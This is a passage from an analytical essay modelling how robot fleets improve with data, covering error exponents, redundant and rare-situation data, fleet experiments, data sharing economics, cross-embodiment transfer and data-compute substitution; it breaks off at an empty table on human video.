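For robots that learn many kinds of work, a β between 0.1 and 0.4 is defensible. The upper half of the range fits tasks that resemble the training data, and 0.1 to 0.2 is a better guess for unfamiliar tasks. For narrow tasks, β can be well above or below this range. The range applies only if the method stays fixed and the model is large enough. Most of the experiments behind it increased the data by only about a factor of ten. At β = 0.1, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data, so predicting even one halving means extrapolating well beyond those experiments.

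These values should not be used directly as η in the fleet equations, because the effect of data on output also depends on the failure rate. If a robot's useful output is the number of attempts that succeed, and a share e of attempts fails, then 1% more data raises output by β·e/(1 − e) percent. This equals β when half of the attempts fail, β/9 when 10% fail, and β/99 when 1% fail.

Suppose instead that every failure stops the robot until a person helps, and that it spends most of its day waiting. Its output is then nearly proportional to 1/e, and η equals β. With β = 0.2 and a failure rate of 10%, η could be 0.02 or 0.2 depending on how the robot's owner deals with failures. For the self-reproducing fleet with α = φ = 1, the growth rate doubles after 46 fleet doublings if η is 0.02, and after six if η is 0.2.

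Failure rates also don't measure gains in speed. GEN-1 reduced the failure rate at folding boxes from 19% to 1%, and the time per box from about 34 seconds to 12. Together, these raised the number of correctly folded boxes per hour of folding about 3.4-fold. Greater reliability accounts for a factor of 1.2, and speed for a factor of 2.8.

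## Redundant data and rare situations in large fleets

The error exponent β describes how much robots gain from extra data when the new data are as varied as the old. A working fleet may not supply such data, because a robot's thousandth hour in one warehouse mostly repeats its first. The fleet-data exponent φ accounts for this repetition. It is 1 if doubling the fleet doubles the flow of effective data, and 0 if the extra robots record nothing new.

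### Counting correlated hours

Statisticians face the same problem when they sample people or animals in groups. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that individuals from one farm or village tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number chosen at random.

Suppose that a robot works m hours at one site and that any two of those hours have a correlation of ρ. This is 0 if they are no more alike than hours from different sites, and 1 if they are identical. The average of the m hours then has a variance of (1 + (m−1)ρ)/m times that of a single hour, whereas the average of n independent hours has a variance of 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of hours:

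n = m/(1 + (m−1)ρ)

The denominator is the *design effect*, the factor by which researchers must enlarge a study that samples whole groups. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, ρ is usually between 0 and 0.20 in practice, with a very wide range. The table assumes a ρ of 0.05 for robots:

| Fleet | Recorded hours | Effective hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robots at 1,000 sites, 2,000 hours each | 2 million | 19,800 |
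| The same robots, 4,000 hours each | 4 million | 19,900 |
| 2,000 robots at the same 1,000 sites, 2,000 hours each | 4 million | 19,900 |
| 2,000 robots at 2,000 sites, 2,000 hours each | 4 million | 39,600 |
| 1,000 robots at one site, 2,000 hours each | 2 million | 20 |

A site yields at most 1/ρ effective hours, which is 20 here, and a robot collects half of that in its first 19 hours. φ therefore depends on where new robots go. It is 1 if each one goes to a new site and almost 0 if they all go to existing sites. If the number of sites grows as the square root of the number of robots, φ is about 0.5.

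The formula underestimates effective hours at sites that change. If a warehouse replaced all its goods and shelving every month, each month would count as a new site, and a robot would collect about 215 effective hours a year instead of 20. But the formula overestimates effective hours when sites resemble each other, as the branches of one supermarket chain do. If hours from different sites have a correlation of 0.001, the first fleet in the table has about 950 effective hours, and doubling the number of sites raises this only to about 980. The formula also describes the precision of an average, which is much simpler than training a neural network, so it can show the general pattern but can't be used to calculate a robot's success rate.

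Experiments also show that robots tend to perform better when trained in more environments, even if the amount of data stays about the same. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers collected over 40,000 human demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, according to *HubEgo-100K* (2026). In a water-pouring task, the score rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with sixteen. Using four objects in each of the sixteen environments instead of one made no difference. The 2024 paper reports that more environments still helped when the total number of demonstrations was kept roughly constant. *HubEgo-100K* also reviews an experiment with a fixed number of samples, in which performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104. With 104 locations,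 the model did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes.

Large datasets contain many near-copies. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a model that predicts video of a robot's actions, found that recordings of both robots and people often repeat very similar tasks in the same scene. It treated two clips as duplicates only if both the scene and the movements matched. This seems right, since washing up and laying the table teach a robot different skills even in the same kitchen.

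### Why rare situations take so much data

Even fully independent hours have diminishing returns, because a robot meets the common situations first. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a learner that simply memorizes each situation together with the right response. It makes a mistake only when it meets a situation for the first time. If situation k has frequency f_k, the chance that the next one is new after n observations is

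unseen share = Σ f_k·(1 − f_k)ⁿ

Each term is the chance that situation k comes next, multiplied by the chance that it has not come up in n tries.

Now let the k-th commonest situation have frequency c·k^(−(1+a)), where c is a constant and a larger *a* means that rare situations make up less of the total. Word frequencies in text roughly follow such a law. After n observations, the learner has probably met every situation with n·f_k above 1, which means all those up to about K = (c·n)^(1/(1+a)). The frequencies beyond K add up to about (c/a)·K^(−a). Substituting for K shows that the unseen share falls as

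n^(−a/(1+a))

This is a power law with an error exponent β = a/(1+a):

| a | β | Data needed to halve the unseen share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 2,048 times as much |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |

The range of 0.1 to 0.4 for β, from the experiments on training data, corresponds to an *a* between about 0.11 and 0.67.

Redundancy and rarity compound each other. With a = 0.5, a learner that had seen two million independent hours, with one situation in each, would find 0.7% of situations new. If redundancy makes those two million hours equivalent to only 20,000 independent hours, the learner would find 3.5% of situations new, and the fleet would need a hundred times as many sites to reduce that to 0.7%.

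The unseen share falls faster in a narrow task. If the task has only 100 situations, all equally common, the unseen share falls exponentially and is below 1% after 500 observations. If the frequencies fall exponentially with k, the unseen share falls as 1/n, so β is 1. This faster decline means that a fleet doing a narrow task soon has little left to learn. It could also be why some single-task experiments have such high exponents.

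Real robots can generalize, which Hutter's model leaves out, and he calls it a toy model. A robot that can pick up one mug can probably pick up a slightly different one. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts his model with data generated by layers of hidden rules, where error falls along an S-shaped curve as the learner infers the rules. But a robot may also need many encounters with a situation before it can handle it. If it needs a hundred, the company needs about a hundred times as much data for the same result, but the exponent of the learning curve doesn't change.

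### Robots that seldom fail

In It Can Think, Paxton doubts the data loop because of both problems. A robot reliable enough to deploy rarely fails in a way that engineers can learn from. When it does, the robot encounters the failure once and moves on, so engineers never see the full range of ways that step of the task can go wrong. Paxton's example is a Xiaomi robot that inserts self-tapping nuts. Its success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months, which Paxton considers impressive but slow.

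Paxton also argues that there is far too much to explore. Describing a two-armed mobile robot takes 18 numbers, and each object nearby adds six. With ten possible values for each number, one object gives 10²⁴ combinations and ten objects give 10⁷⁸. This count overstates the difficulty, because most combinations are useless and neighbouring ones need nearly the same action. Paxton accepts that the useful regions are limited, but they are still easy to miss.

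The shortage of failures is simple to add to the growth model. Let robots fail at a rate proportional to D^(−β), where D is effective data, and suppose that only failures teach them anything. With φ = 1, the data equation becomes

dD/dt = R·D^(−β)

For a self-reproducing fleet with α = 1, the fleet equation is still dR/dt = s·D^η·R, leaving out wear. Dividing one by the other gives dR/dD = s·D^(η+β), so R eventually rises in proportion to D^(1+η+β). Putting this back into the data equation gives

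dD/dt = constant × D^(1+η)

The two β terms cancel. Growth still accelerates for any positive η, because the fleet grows fast enough to make up for each robot's falling failure rate. The blow-up comes only a little later, after (1+η+β)/(η·g) years instead of (1+η)/(η·g), where g is the initial growth rate.

For a demand-led fleet, R = D^(εη), so dD/dt = D^(εη−β). This accelerates only if

εη > 1 + β

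whereas εη above 1 was enough before. The table compares the two assumptions for η = β = 0.2 and φ = 1:

| | Every hour is useful | Only failures are useful |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fleet: time needed to halve the failure rate | 32 times as long | 64 times as long |
| Self-reproducing fleet, α = 1, first doubling in a year: time to blow-up | 8.7 years | 10.1 years |
| The same fleet: growth before its growth rate doubles | 64-fold | 128-fold |
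| Self-reproducing fleet: lowest α for acceleration | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Demand-led fleet: lowest ε for acceleration | 5 | 6 |

Rare failures therefore hurt a company with a fixed number of robots much more than a growing fleet. With β between 0.1 and 0.4, rare failures raise the demand threshold by 10% to 40%. This effect is smaller than Paxton's argument might suggest, and small compared with the uncertainty in η.

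Paxton's other objection, that a robot confined to one task meets nothing that would help with the next, seems the more serious of the two, and no value of β in the equation can represent it. In Hutter's terms, such a robot draws from a short list of situations and has soon seen them all. Effective data then stop growing no matter how many robots join, and a fleet that depends on buyers stops growing too.

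### Where new experience could come from

Paxton makes an exception for homes, because every home is different. When a household robot gets stuck, companies such as Weave Robotics and 1X can have a remote operator take over, which records the right action in the situation where the robot needed it. Paxton still considers this a very difficult way to collect data. But the experiment with 104 locations suggests that the variety is valuable, and each new customer adds a new site.

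Human corrections can improve a robot far more per hour than further demonstrations. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports that a robot's success at folding clothes rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120, but was 82% with 160. The remaining failures began in positions that the demonstrators never got into. In *SOP*'s direct comparison on restocking shelves, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with human corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80%.

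These gains probably shrink as robots improve. *Physical AI* describes a system in which the robot requests help less often as its model gets better, which matches the assumption behind the D^(−β) term.

Engineers can also get more out of each failure. The system in *F4R* (2026) reconstructs failures that a robot has encountered and trains on the reconstructions, which partly addresses the problem that a robot encounters each failure only once. Average success on two tasks rose from 62.5% to 92.5% after two rounds. On one of the tasks, putting a cup on a coaster, success fell from 60% to 50% after the first round before reaching 90%. Fixing one failure can evidently cause others, so a fleet may have to keep collecting failures to check its fixes.

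*Selective uploading* means that robots send back only failures and unfamiliar scenes. This saves storage and training time. It can also improve the model, since *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) cites evidence that adding redundant demonstrations can lower performance even if all of them are successful. Selection makes an hour of uploaded data more useful, but it doesn't change how φ depends on the variety of sites, because robots can't upload situations that none of them has met.

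A large fleet produces many failures even if each robot rarely fails. Suppose that 1,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year, make 12 attempts an hour and succeed 99.9% of the time. Together they would fail 24,000 times a year. If a person needs five minutes to correct each failure, the corrections would take 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time job. Ten such robots would fail only 240 times. Paxton expects scale to solve the problem eventually if the robots do interesting work and companies can use and share the data.

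It is less clear how much new information those 24,000 failures contain, since most could be repeats of a few common mistakes. Paxton notes that Tesla's millions of miles of driving data did not by themselves produce a driverless taxi. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) draws a similar lesson from self-driving cars, which is that more data is not enough for reliability in rare situations and robots also need safeguards, such as a way to detect that they are about to fail.

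### What fleet experiments imply for φ

In *Learning while Deploying*, the four-hour experiment by Wang and colleagues, four of the 16 robots restocked groceries. Three robots worked on each of four long tasks: making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes. During practice, the average score rose from 0.79 to 0.91 on the long tasks, but only from 0.97 to 0.99 on the grocery tasks. Robots that were already reliable had little left to learn, as Paxton would expect. The experiment provides no evidence about φ because the researchers never varied the number of robots.

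*SOP* did vary the fleet size, from one robot to four, and the time to reach 80% success gave a φ of about 0.63. Going from one robot to two implies a φ of 0.46, while going from two to four implies 0.82. With only one training time for each fleet size, the difference could easily be noise.

A much larger experiment, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used up to 96 robots and kept the collection time per robot fixed. Its researchers first trained a model on demonstrations and human corrections, then let the robots practise on their own for seven or eight hours. People only reset the tables and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, the system looked up successful recordings of the same moment, from any robot in the fleet, and trained more heavily on those. The hardest of the five tasks was packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which took two to three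 minutes. The researchers tested each model on two robots that had not taken part in training:

| Robots in training | Success | Failures in 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 79.2% | 25 |
| 4 | 50.8% | 59 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 35 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 16 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 9 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 |

If data D grow with the number of robots R as R^φ, and failures fall as D^(−β), then failures fall as R^(−φβ), so the table gives only the product φβ. This product is 0.7 between 16 and 64 robots and 1.2 between 16 and 96. The difference between the two estimates is due to four failures.

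The same results would fit a φ of 1 with a β of 0.9, or a φ of 0.6 with a β of 1.5. A φ close to 0 looks very unlikely, because the extra robots clearly helped. The product of φ and β, 0.9, is far above the 0.1 to 0.4 that seems reasonable for β in general-purpose robots, presumably because the fleet was learning a single task with few situations. Computing power may also have contributed, since the system used one training process for every four robots.

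With four or eight robots, the model performed worse after practice than before. The researchers suggest that small fleets recorded too few kinds of success to match the failures. A power law cannot describe this, and a company testing the idea on eight robots might have given up on it. Results also depended on how the system used the data. With 16 robots, success fell from 86.7% to 64.2% when the system sampled all successful recordings equally instead of looking up relevant ones.

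The larger fleet helped partly because its robots varied, since even robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration. In the earlier stage with human corrections, a model trained on one robot had a 1% success rate at plugging in a phone charger on the two test robots, compared with 59% for a model trained on four. Training on eight robots gave no further gain. For assembling a stool, 16 robots gave a worse result than eight, perhaps because the operators could not supervise so many. The tests used new robots but the same tasks, so they offer little evidence about a fleet that spreads to new workplaces.

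The best evidence for that comes from a simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained one model by trial and error to pick up household objects. They varied the number of training tasks from 1 to 144, where each task was one object in one scene. The model made 20 attempts at each task per round, usually for ten rounds, so the total data grew with the number of tasks, as it would in a fleet where every new robot gets a new job.

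The model started with a success rate of about 30%. After training on one task, it did worse on objects it had not trained on. After training on many tasks, the best method raised success by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 points on new objects. Imitating successful attempts, without also learning to judge which actions were promising, helped much less.

Korniak and colleagues also compared different kinds of variety in the training data. Training on one object in 16 scenes hardly improved the model's performance on other objects, while training on eight objects in one scene each improved performance on both new objects and new scenes. More attempts at the same tasks brought diminishing gains. In a second set of simulated tasks, which had much less in common, training on as many as 64 tasks did not improve performance on the rest.

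φ is therefore not a fixed property of robots. For a company that keeps moving into new kinds of workplace, a value between 0.5 and 1 is a reasonable guess, though it rests mostly on fleets of up to four real robots and on simulation. For one that adds robots to similar warehouses, φ could be close to 0. The difference matters most when growth depends on buyers. With φ included, the demand-led condition becomes φεη > 1 + β. If η and β are both 0.2, halving φ from 1 to 0.5 raises the lowest ε for acceleration from 6 to 12, a much larger change than the shortage of failures causes.

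## Data that every robot can use at once

In the fleet equations, every robot can use all the effective data D, however many robots there are. A million robots can run copies of the same trained model, and ten companies can train on the same recordings. Economists call this property *nonrivalry*, meaning that one user's use of a thing leaves no less of it for others. A battery lacks this property because it can power only one robot at a time.

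### Why nonrival data give increasing returns

Suppose an industrial town has 1,000 robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they need. An identical second town would need its own robots and buildings but could copy the first town's software, so it would double output without any new data. If effective data doubled as well, each robot would become 2^η times as productive and output would rise by a factor of 2^(1+η), or 2.3 if η is 0.2. Doubling every input would then more than double output, which economists call *increasing returns*.

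If data were rival, each robot would need its own share, and capability would depend on the data per robot, D/R. With α = φ = 1 and no wear, the fleet equation would become

dR/dt = s·(D/R)^η·R

If robots had to divide the data among themselves, doubling both the fleet and the data would leave D/R unchanged, so production would only double. The fleet and the data would eventually grow at the same constant percentage rate, whatever the value of η. The acceleration in the self-reproducing fleet with α = 1 therefore comes entirely from nonrivalry.

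Companies can still keep competitors from using nonrival data, a separate property that economists call *excludability*. Encryption, for example, makes recordings useless to competitors, even though sharing them would not degrade anyone's copy. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) suggests that data may be easier to lock up than ideas. Engineers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, but they can't memorize a million hours of video.

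### Who gets to use the data

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm with L workers and D units of data produces

Y = D^η·L

Each unit sold generates one unit of data, much as each mile in a Tesla generates a mile of recordings. If there are N equal firms, each has

D = [w·x + (1−w)·z·N]·Y

where x is the share of its own data that the firm may use, z is the share of other firms' data that it can get, and w is the weight on its own data. Putting this into the first equation gives

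Y = ([w·x + (1−w)·z·N]^η·L)^(1/(1−η))

The exponent 1/(1−η) comes from the data loop, in which output generates data and data raise output. The loop doesn't cause runaway growth, because data last only one period and the economy cannot manufacture workers. If the economy could manufacture workers, as it could with robots that build robots, growth would accelerate for any positive η.

The N in the equation is the gain from sharing. Each firm learns only from its own customers if z is zero, but its data grow with the number of firms if z is positive.

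How much firms share depends on who owns the data. Jones and Tonetti work through an example with η = 0.06, in which people dislike losing privacy and a firm that sells all its data adds 20% a year to the rate at which competitors displace it:

| Who controls the data | Data that other firms can use | Consumption, relative to the best outcome | Welfare, relative to the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
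| An ideal planner | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 13% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Firms, but the law bans data sales | 0% | 49% | 40% |

Firms hoard data because they fear being displaced. Consumers don't have this fear and sell their data to anyone who pays enough to make up for the lost privacy.

Such a small η can halve consumption in the last row because the example has about 84,000 firms under a ban, all of which could have learned from one another. In an industry of ten firms, the same η would give a loss of about 14%. Jones and Tonetti say that the example is not a formal calibration.

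If households and warehouse operators owned the data recorded by robots on their premises, they could license the same recordings to several robot makers. Jones and Tonetti make this case for Tesla drivers in *Consumers should own their data*. They accept that the cars would cost more, but think drivers could recover the difference by selling their data.

The argument is weaker for data that somebody has to pay for. Jones and Tonetti treat data as a free by-product of sales, so their model leaves out spending on data collection that exclusive ownership might encourage. Figure, for example, would probably pay for much less data if its competitors could train on it.

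### What perfect prediction is worth

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about growth. In their model, a firm chooses a production technique a and tries to match the best technique, which is θ + u. Here θ drifts over time and data help to predict it, while u is random and no data can predict it. In the simplest version, the quality of the firm's product is

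A = Ā − (a − θ − u)²

where Ā is the quality that a perfect match would give. If Ω is the precision of the firm's forecast of θ (one divided by its variance), expected quality is Ā − 1/Ω − σ², where σ² is the variance of u. Take Ā = 1 and σ² = 0.1. Raising Ω from 2 to 4 raises quality from 0.4 to 0.65, raising it to 8 gives 0.775, and no amount of data gives more than 0.9.

Growth can still accelerate at first. A firm with little data makes poor products, so it sells little and learns little. Once it has enough data, this cycle speeds up, and the firm's growth follows an S-curve. New firms may sell at a loss to gather data, much as a robot company might run an unprofitable fleet until its robots earn enough to cover the cost of replacing them.

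Data can sustain growth in the long run only if perfect foresight would make output infinite and nothing that matters to production is truly random. Farboodi and Veldkamp find both conditions implausible. A society that knew tomorrow's best technique could at most produce today what it would otherwise have produced tomorrow, which is a finite amount. They make one exception for data used in research, because if each better prediction permanently adds to quality, the additions can continue without limit.

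Both models have nonrival data and a feedback loop, but they differ in the value of eliminating the last errors. Suppose the error e falls as D^(−β) in both. As data grows, output levels off if it equals Ā − e but rises without limit, with η = β, if it equals 1/e. Jones and Tonetti mention 1/e as one possible link between errors and productivity but don't rely on it, and they suspect that sharing would still be beneficial if the returns to data had a ceiling.

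For a robot doing one fixed job, Farboodi and Veldkamp's premise fits better, even when failures are very expensive. Suppose that an attempt takes five minutes and that after each failure the robot waits two hours for a person:

| Failure rate | Average time per attempt, with waiting | Successful attempts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 minutes | 3.2 |
| 1% | 6.2 minutes | 9.6 |
| 0.1% | 5.1 minutes | 11.7 |
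| 0 | 5 minutes | 12 |

The first tenfold cut in failures triples output, the second adds 22%, and all further cuts combined add less than 3%. A power law is a good approximation only while the robot spends most of its time waiting.

Imitation sets another ceiling, since a robot that perfectly predicts a person's movements works only as well as that person. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes how developers get past this ceiling by letting robots learn from their own experience. In one system, this roughly doubled the work done per hour on the hardest tasks and halved the failures. But the speed at which an arm can move still limits how much it can do. Data that teach robots new jobs are more like the research exception, because each new job adds to what the robots could already do.

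A self-reproducing fleet would keep growing exponentially even if its capability had a ceiling. Farboodi and Veldkamp's result is about growth from data alone, in an economy where extra capital has diminishing returns. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi and colleagues argue that data behave differently than in either of these models when used to train AI that firms can copy at scale.

### Ten companies or one pool

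Suppose that ten equal companies each train only on data from their own robots. With φ = 1, each has a tenth of the industry's data, so its robots reach 10^(−η) of the capability that pooling would give:

| η | Two companies | Ten companies | A hundred companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 63% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 81% | 50% | 25% |

The loss is smaller if the companies' robots do similar work, because much of the pooled data would repeat. The fraction is then 10^(−φη), or 71% for η = 0.3 and φ = 0.5.

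If each company keeps a constant share of the fleet, splitting the data has the same effect as multiplying s, the rate at which robots build robots, by 10^(−φη). The exponents don't change, so the condition for acceleration is still α + φη > 1 for robots that build robots and φεη > 1 for robots that buyers order.

Pooling data does change the dates. With α = φ = 1, η = 0.3 and no wear, a self-reproducing fleet whose companies pool their data initially doubles in one year and reaches infinity after 6.3 years. If ten companies start with the same total fleet and data but don't pool, their fleets initially take about two years to double and reach infinity after about 11 years.

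The smallest viable fleet changes even more. Each company has to get through its unprofitable early period on its own data, so each needs as many robots as a single pooled fleet would. In the earlier example with η = 0.2, the minimum was about 33,000 robots, so ten separate companies would need about 330,000 in total. The factor of ten is the same for any η. An industry could therefore have enough robots in total to take off while every company in it has too few. This is a strong reason to merge, and Jones and Tonetti note that the firms in their model would like to do so.

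Splitting the data does more damage if the number of companies grows in proportion to the fleet. Each company then stays the same size and gathers data at a steady rate, so robots don't improve any faster as the industry grows. Even with α = 1, the fleet's growth rate would rise only as the η-th power of time, and the fleet would never reach infinity. Sharing with a fixed number of partners doesn't help, since the rate at which each company receives data would still not grow with the industry.

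Evidence from other businesses suggests that pooling may achieve less than these formulas imply. Jones and Tonetti cite Chiou and Tucker, who found little evidence that keeping logs for a shorter time makes search engines less accurate. Jones and Tonetti also cite a study of Amazon by Bajari and colleagues, in which sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it, but hardly improved as the number of products in its category grew.

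Neither result transfers easily to robots. A search engine that deletes old logs still has a huge number of recent ones, so the first study mostly shows that old searches add little when a company has plenty of new ones. The Amazon result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to pool data, because it suggests that records of one thing may be of little help in predicting another. But a sales forecast covers a single product, whereas robot makers train one model to handle many objects and places. In robot experiments, variety has usually helped more than extra hours in the same place.

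### Data from other robot bodies

Pooling also helps only if one company's recordings are useful to another's robots, which may have different arms, hands and cameras. Suppose an hour of data recorded on a different robot body is worth τ hours recorded on the robot's own. Companies with the most data to share would then gain the least from pooling. With η = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, access to everyone else's data would raise capability by 3% for a company that already has half of the industry's data, by 21% for one with a tenth, and by 105% for one with a hundredth.

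Open X-Embodiment, the best-known pooling experiment, combined data from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. *Physical AI* reports that a model trained on the combined data beat the original methods in four of five settings with little data, but did not beat a model trained for one particular robot where data were plentiful.

Direct comparisons also put τ below 1. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, taught a robot to clear new objects from a table. They tested 400 demonstrations from a different robot and, separately, recordings of people. Both improved on the baseline, but neither was as good as data from the robot itself. On two other tasks, human recordings were nearly as good as the robot's own data.

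*π0.7* (2026) reports the most impressive transfer so far. Its model folded shirts with an 80% success rate on a large two-armed robot for which it had no folding data. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded shirts with that robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. This shows that a skill can move to a very different body, but we can't conclude that τ is 1, because the experiment did not include a model trained on the large robot's own folding data.

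τ seems to rise as the pool grows. Kareer and colleagues found that human recordings gave no benefit when the model had seen little variety in its earlier training, and clear gains when it had seen a lot, including other robot bodies. In *UniWAM* (2026), adding human data made performance worse in small training sets and began to help at about 1,000 hours. For a while, then, a growing pool could bring higher returns than experiments on a single robot would predict.

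τ can also be negative. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) describes a pool in which most of the data came from four-legged robots. Two humanoids did much worse after training on the pool than after training alone, but only when the pool contained many poor-quality attempts. A humanoid company could lose by joining such a pool.

Better preparation of the data can help. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a common format for the movements of different robots. With this format, prediction error fell steadily as the training set grew from 1% of the pooled data to all of it. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) found that matched demonstrations, in which different robots do similar tasks in similar scenes, helped more than adding variety, especially when the robots had different hands. Competitors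 would have to cooperate closely to produce matched data, not just hand over old recordings.

He and Xu conclude that a new robot still needs some data of its own, but that pooling data reduces that need. They found no independent replication of any transfer result that met their definition, so any value of τ is a rough guess. The value matters even to a company that shares no data, because each time the company redesigns its robot's hand, its earlier recordings become data from a different body.

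## Substitution among data, compute and physical capital

The fleet equations contain one stock of data and no computing power, so they assume that engineers can always train on all the data they have. A real company may have too few chips to use all its recordings, or too few recordings to make full use of its chips. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how well the plentiful input can make up for the scarce one.

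### When only one input grows

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. As an input X₂ becomes more plentiful relative to another input X₁, its marginal product falls relative to that of X₁. σ is the percentage by which X₂/X₁ must rise to lower this relative marginal product by 1%. If σ is high, a company can add a lot of X₂ before an extra unit loses much of its value.

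The usual formula assumes that σ is the same for every mix of inputs. This is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, here with equal weights:

output = (½·X₁^ρ + ½·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, but it approaches √(X₁·X₂). The table keeps X₁ at 1 and raises X₂, starting from an output of 1:

| σ | X₂ = 10 | X₂ = 100 | X₂ unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
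| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output, and that ceiling is five times as high at σ = 0.77 as at σ = 0.5. The differences in output between values of σ are modest after a tenfold increase in the abundant input and very large after a hundredfold increase. Most robot experiments cover about a tenfold range, so it would be hard to distinguish a σ of 1 from a σ of 2 using their results.

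### What scaling laws imply

Engineers can reduce a model's prediction error by making the model larger as well as by adding data. The Chinchilla law, a standard formula for language models, adds the two effects. With the same exponent *a* for both, it is

L = E + A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−a)

Here L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters in the model, D the amount of training data and E the error that neither can remove. One more parameter reduces the error by a·A·N^(−a−1), and one more unit of data reduces it by a·B·D^(−a−1). The marginal product of data relative to that of model size is therefore proportional to (N/D)^(1+a). When D/N rises by 1%, this falls by about (1+a) percent, so

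σ = 1/(1+a)

σ is about 0.77 when a = 0.3. The same value applies to capability if model size and data affect it only through the error.

Suppose model size and data each account for half of the removable error. Ten times as much data cuts that error by 25%. Unlimited data would cut it by 50%, but so would ten times as much data combined with a model ten times as large. If data double every year and model size only every two years, nearly all the remaining removable error eventually comes from model size, and progress slows to the rate that model growth allows.

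The value of σ depends partly on the formula. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) examined 404 language models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. The gain from each additional unit of data fell roughly as D^(−1.3), as an *a* of 0.3 implies, and the gain from each additional parameter fell at about the same rate. But the two inputs reinforced each other slightly, which the Chinchilla law rules out. With the measured slopes, the relative marginal product falls by about 1.4% for each 1% rise in D/N, so σ is about 0.7.

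To allow for the interaction, Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the two terms to a further power. This cut the forecast error by more than half for models that were larger, or trained on more data, than those used in the fit. An older formula by Kaplan and colleagues links the exponents more tightly, and would give a σ of 0.5 if size and data had equal exponents. A fair range of σ for language models therefore seems to be 0.5 to 0.8.

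The evidence for robots is only qualitative. For example, one-billion-parameter GEN-0 models stopped improving while larger ones continued to improve. An error exponent β measured on a model of fixed size will tend towards zero as data accumulate, even if the same data would be useful to a larger model.

### Computing power in robot models

Training uses computing power roughly in proportion to model size times data. If the best model size and the amount of data grow at the same rate, a hundred times as much computing power is best spent on a model ten times as large with ten times as much data. *Physical AI* includes a study of 500,000 hours of driving in which the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the data. At that ratio, the same increase in computing power would call for a model 16 times as large and about six times as much data. In either case, a company needs more data to make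 good use of much more computing power.

Robot developers may have been in this position last year. Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically used about 1% of the training compute of frontier models in other fields. This percentage compares two trend lines in August 2025. For example, Figure's first Helix model took about 9 × 10²² operations to train, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in the same month, took about 2,400 times as many.

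Even 1% overstates the computing power used for robot training, because Epoch AI counts all the training of any part of a model that affects the robot's actions, including earlier training on text and images. The largest training effort it found for robotics itself used about 10²³ operations, roughly a two-thousandth of the frontier trend. However, the comparison excludes computing power used to generate synthetic data, as well as Google's Gemini Robotics and many other models whose training compute Epoch AI could not estimate.

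Epoch AI notes that many of the strongest manipulation models come from laboratories that also build far larger models, so a lack of chips is unlikely to explain the gap in size. It considers scarce data a key constraint. If data became less scarce, these laboratories could use their spare computing power to improve manipulation models rapidly. This fits a σ below 1. However, the conclusion about data is based on conversations with experts and public comments, and Epoch AI adds that robot hardware may also limit progress.

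The 1% may also be out of date. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the entire public supply of robot recordings at about 20,000 hours. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* has since used over 100,000 hours of manipulation data, and GEN-1 over half a million. Neither company reached these totals mainly by running more robots.

### What an hour of human video is worth

Developers can train robots on data from the robots' own experience, teleoperation (a person steering the robot), people wearing sensors or cameras, ordinary video and simulation. If these sources were perfect substitutes, effective data would be a weighted sum of them, with each hour of human video counting as a fixed number of robot hours.

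The best comparison comes from Ma and colleagues. They trained the same model on up to 5,000 hours of first-person human video or up to 5,000 hours of teleoperated robot data. Each version then had further training on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. The table gives the prediction error on robot recordings:

| Initial training | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
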